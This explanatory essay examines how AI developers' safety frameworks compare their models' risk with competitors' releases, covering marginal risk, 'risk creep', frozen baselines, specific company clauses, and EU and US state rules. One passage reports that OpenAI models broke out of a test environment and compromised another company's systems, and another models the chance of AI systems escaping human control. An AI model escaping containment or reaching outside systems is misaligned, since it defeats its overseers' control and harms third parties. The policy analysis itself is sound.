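A developer can accept that safety decisions need a threshold but argue that the threshold should move when a competitor releases something dangerous. This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other systems or tools already pose. If anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, one more source may add very little risk.

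*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, accepts marginal risk as a generally sensible measure, partly because the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate. A developer can measure marginal risk against what people do unaided, models from an earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's current one. The brief objects to using a competitor's model as the baseline, which at least six companies' safety frameworks allowed or implied in October 2025.

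### When refusing prevents little harm

Consider again the developer whose limit of 1 per cent harmful answers came from 1,000 dangerous requests a year, one serious injury per 100 harmful answers and at most one such injury in ten years. But suppose a share *s* of the people it refuses would get the answer from another model and cause the same injury anyway. If the developer counts only the injuries it adds, then

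$$\text{highest acceptable rate} = \frac{0.1}{1000 \times 0.01 \times (1-s)} = \frac{1\%}{1-s}$$

The limit rises to 10 per cent when *s* is 0.9 and to 100 per cent when *s* is 0.99, at which point the developer could drop its safeguards altogether. This reasoning is sound if the value of *s* is right. Safeguards cost money and block some harmless requests, so it is fair to ask how much they reduce risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives this reason for its competitor clause, stating that another developer's unprotected release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

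A small error in *s* can matter a lot. A developer that believed it was 0.99 when it was 0.9 would remove its safeguards and add one injury a year, ten times what it meant to accept. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why *s* might be lower than it seems. Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous and use a famous one instead, or they may find an open-weight model hard to run. They may also get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone, in which case the second model adds risk even if everyone already has the first.

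The argument also applies mostly to misuse. A chatbot that gives bad health advice harms users who weren't looking for bad advice and wouldn't have gone elsewhere for it, so the harm grows with the number of people exposed. The argument applies even less to loss of control, because each additional model adds to the risk. If each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escape is almost 2 per cent with two models and 9.6 per cent with ten.

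### When holding back costs influence

Another argument for looking at competitors is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic uses this argument in its current policy to explain why it dropped its earlier unconditional promises. In the policy as of July 2026, Anthropic said that such a situation had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

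In November 2026, OpenAI similarly argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to ai-today.org's summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

This is harder to check than the claim about refused users, because it depends on what would happen to a company's influence over several years. Every developer can also believe that it is one of the careful ones. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, so strict rules can also benefit a company.

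OpenAI's conduct offers a little evidence. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the company's models broke out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. It still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. So OpenAI could manage a short pause that no competitor had to match, though it might not manage one that lasted a year.

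### Each developer can point to the others

Suppose two companies each release a model that could guide an amateur through building a weapon. The first company says its model adds no risk, because the amateur could use the second company's model instead. The second company makes the same argument, pointing to the first company's model. Both are right about marginal risk, yet the amateur could not build the weapon if neither model existed.

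Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without its asbestos. Courts in some places reject that defence and hold every mine liable. They also suggest that a company that adopts a safeguard and later drops it because of a competitor would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

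Other industries compare risks too, but usually in a way that keeps standards from falling. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. Regulators would probably not let an airline cut its safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

The baseline is also hard to measure. A developer has to establish that the competitor's model has the dangerous capability and that its safeguards are weaker. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was unsure whether its own model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, and it would know less about a competitor's model. Companies keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate their models' capabilities in public. A developer that overestimates a competitor's capabilities, or underestimates its safeguards, will loosen its own safeguards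 without good reason, and commercial pressure encourages both mistakes. Testing each other's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have tried, would help developers avoid them.

### Ten small increases

Even perfect measurements would not stop standards from slipping if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose a new model may be up to 10 per cent riskier than the last one accepted, whoever made it. Ten releases later, the permitted risk is

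$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

times the original. Every developer along the way can truthfully say that it added only a little. The table compares this rule with two others, taking the first model's risk as 1.

| Releases after the first model | Up to 10% above the last model | Up to 10% above the first model | No riskier than the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
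| 10 | 2.59 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" from this use of marginal risk. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster version, in which one careless company leads its competitors to all loosen their safeguards at once.

A rule that allows no increase in risk can also let risk rise. If tests can't reliably detect a difference of less than 10 per cent, then "no riskier than the last model" may in practice mean "no more than 10 per cent riskier".

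Freezing the baseline stops the compounding, and OpenAI and Anthropic both do this in some of their capability thresholds. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat compared with the tools available in 2021. For its CB-2 weapons threshold, Anthropic compares the model's help with what a team could do otherwise, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. No later release can make either test easier to pass. The drawback is that a model may cross the threshold when a dozen others already offer the same help, which is when refusing achieves least.

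A frozen baseline limits the risk of each model but not the total risk. If all eleven models in the example stay in use and their risks add up, the total after ten releases is 18.5 times the original under the moving baseline, 12 times under the frozen one and 11 times if no model may be riskier than the first. The total would be lower if new models replaced old ones. Only a cap on total risk deals with this. With a cap at three times the original, two more models as risky as the first could enter, and after that somebody would have to withdraw a model or make one safer before another could be added. No single company can run such a cap, because it would need reliable risk estimates for its competitors' models and a way to make those competitors comply.

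### What the company frameworks allow

The frameworks differ in what a comparison can change. The Google and Meta rows describe the versions that Williams and colleagues analysed.

| Framework | What other companies' models can affect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires | Company leadership, on advice from an internal safety group and with oversight by a board committee |
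| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether it proceeds when industry-wide risk is high | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, plus the board and a separate trust if the comparison plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The level of security around a model | The company |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model reaches the critical threshold | The company |

OpenAI announced its clause in April 2025 as a way of responding to changes in the AI landscape. The clause lets OpenAI loosen its own safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support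 that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

Staying more protective is a weak condition on its own. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor's stopped 90 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 91 per cent and still be more protective, but it would let through nine times as many dangerous requests as before. Most of the constraint therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself judges.

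The framework also contains a less noticeable comparison. When the internal safety group assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" by other companies. The text doesn't apply the competitor clause's conditions to this step, so a competitor's careless release could influence an ordinary decision without any public announcement. Freezing the capability threshold at 2021 doesn't prevent this, because the comparison affects the safeguards for models that have already crossed the threshold.

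OpenAI did not rely on competitors' releases when it explained its release of Astra, its riskiest so far. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra was the first model to reach the company's critical level for cybersecurity and that OpenAI's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. *Safety overview* (2026) compares Astra only with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework, so the clause on other developers' releases may change.

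Anthropic has already changed its clause a great deal. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It promised to press the US government to act if it lowered them.

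Under the 2026 rewrite, if Anthropic decides that industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because the marginal risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. Mowshowitz paraphrases the marginal-risk excuse as a claim that competitors are worse.

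The policy also uses comparisons to tighten standards. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay if necessary. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar.

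One careless competitor can free Anthropic from both its promises to delay. Suppose Anthropic is alone in the lead and is holding back a model it can't yet show to be safe. Another company then releases a similar model with poor safeguards. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies, even though its own model hasn't changed. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in such a case, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

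The two companies also treat missing evidence differently. OpenAI's competitor clause keeps safeguards in place unless the company can confirm that a competitor has been careless. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors, but it must delay only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. Since companies know so little about one another, this difference could matter more than the wording about risk. Anthropic admits that it often won't know which situation it is in.

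Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers severe risks from highly capable models. In the February 2025 version, Google said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower one, which let it adjust security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This is one of the better uses of a comparison, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a similar one is easy to get elsewhere. Google published another version in April 2026. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers that version an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

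Meta's 2025 framework made the comparison part of the threshold. A model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this is the same reasoning used by the two companies with weapon-building models, and neither model is critical once a second can enable the same attack. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the test. The clauses they quote from Google and Meta don't require either company to announce that it has used a comparison, so outsiders might never know.

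### The EU code and state laws

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, allows comparisons for some purposes. Williams and colleagues read its security commitment as permitting comparison with open models, for much the same reason as Google's clause does. They find it less clear whether a developer may also loosen its safety measures because of a competitor.

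The Code also has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know enough about the reference model, which in practice favours the developer's own earlier models. If the new model does no better on relevant capability tests and creates no new route to serious harm, the developer can skip some steps, such as evaluation by independent experts. This reduces testing and paperwork without raising the acceptable level of risk. The developer makes the initial judgment, and the EU's AI Office supervises compliance.

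The Code also requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to meet or exceed best practice (METR, 2025), so what counts as adequate should rise as other companies improve.

California's SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, either fixed or relative to other models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds. Its definition of catastrophic risk makes one comparison, excluding information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A textbook or website can therefore count as a baseline, but a competitor's chatbot can't, so developers can't excuse providing such information by citing each other's models. The law doesn't stop a company from writing a framework in which acceptable risk depends on what competitors release.

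New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports and sets no standard relative to other models. Company policies therefore still matter a great deal under both laws. GovAI describes such policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework defines systemic risk partly by fixed amounts of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of damage from one incident, and uses the same 2021 baseline for biological threats. But OpenAI says that this document and the Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, together describe its practices.

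### Binding everyone at once

If every developer had to meet the same limit, a careful one would lose much less by obeying it. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the leading companies to act collectively, alongside government measures, to keep safety in step with capabilities. In its November proposal, OpenAI suggested a series of shared thresholds and said developers should show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It left open where the first threshold should be and what would count as passing.

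A shared limit would address the worry about lost influence better than the worry about pointless refusals. It would bind only the developers that joined or that governments could reach, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.
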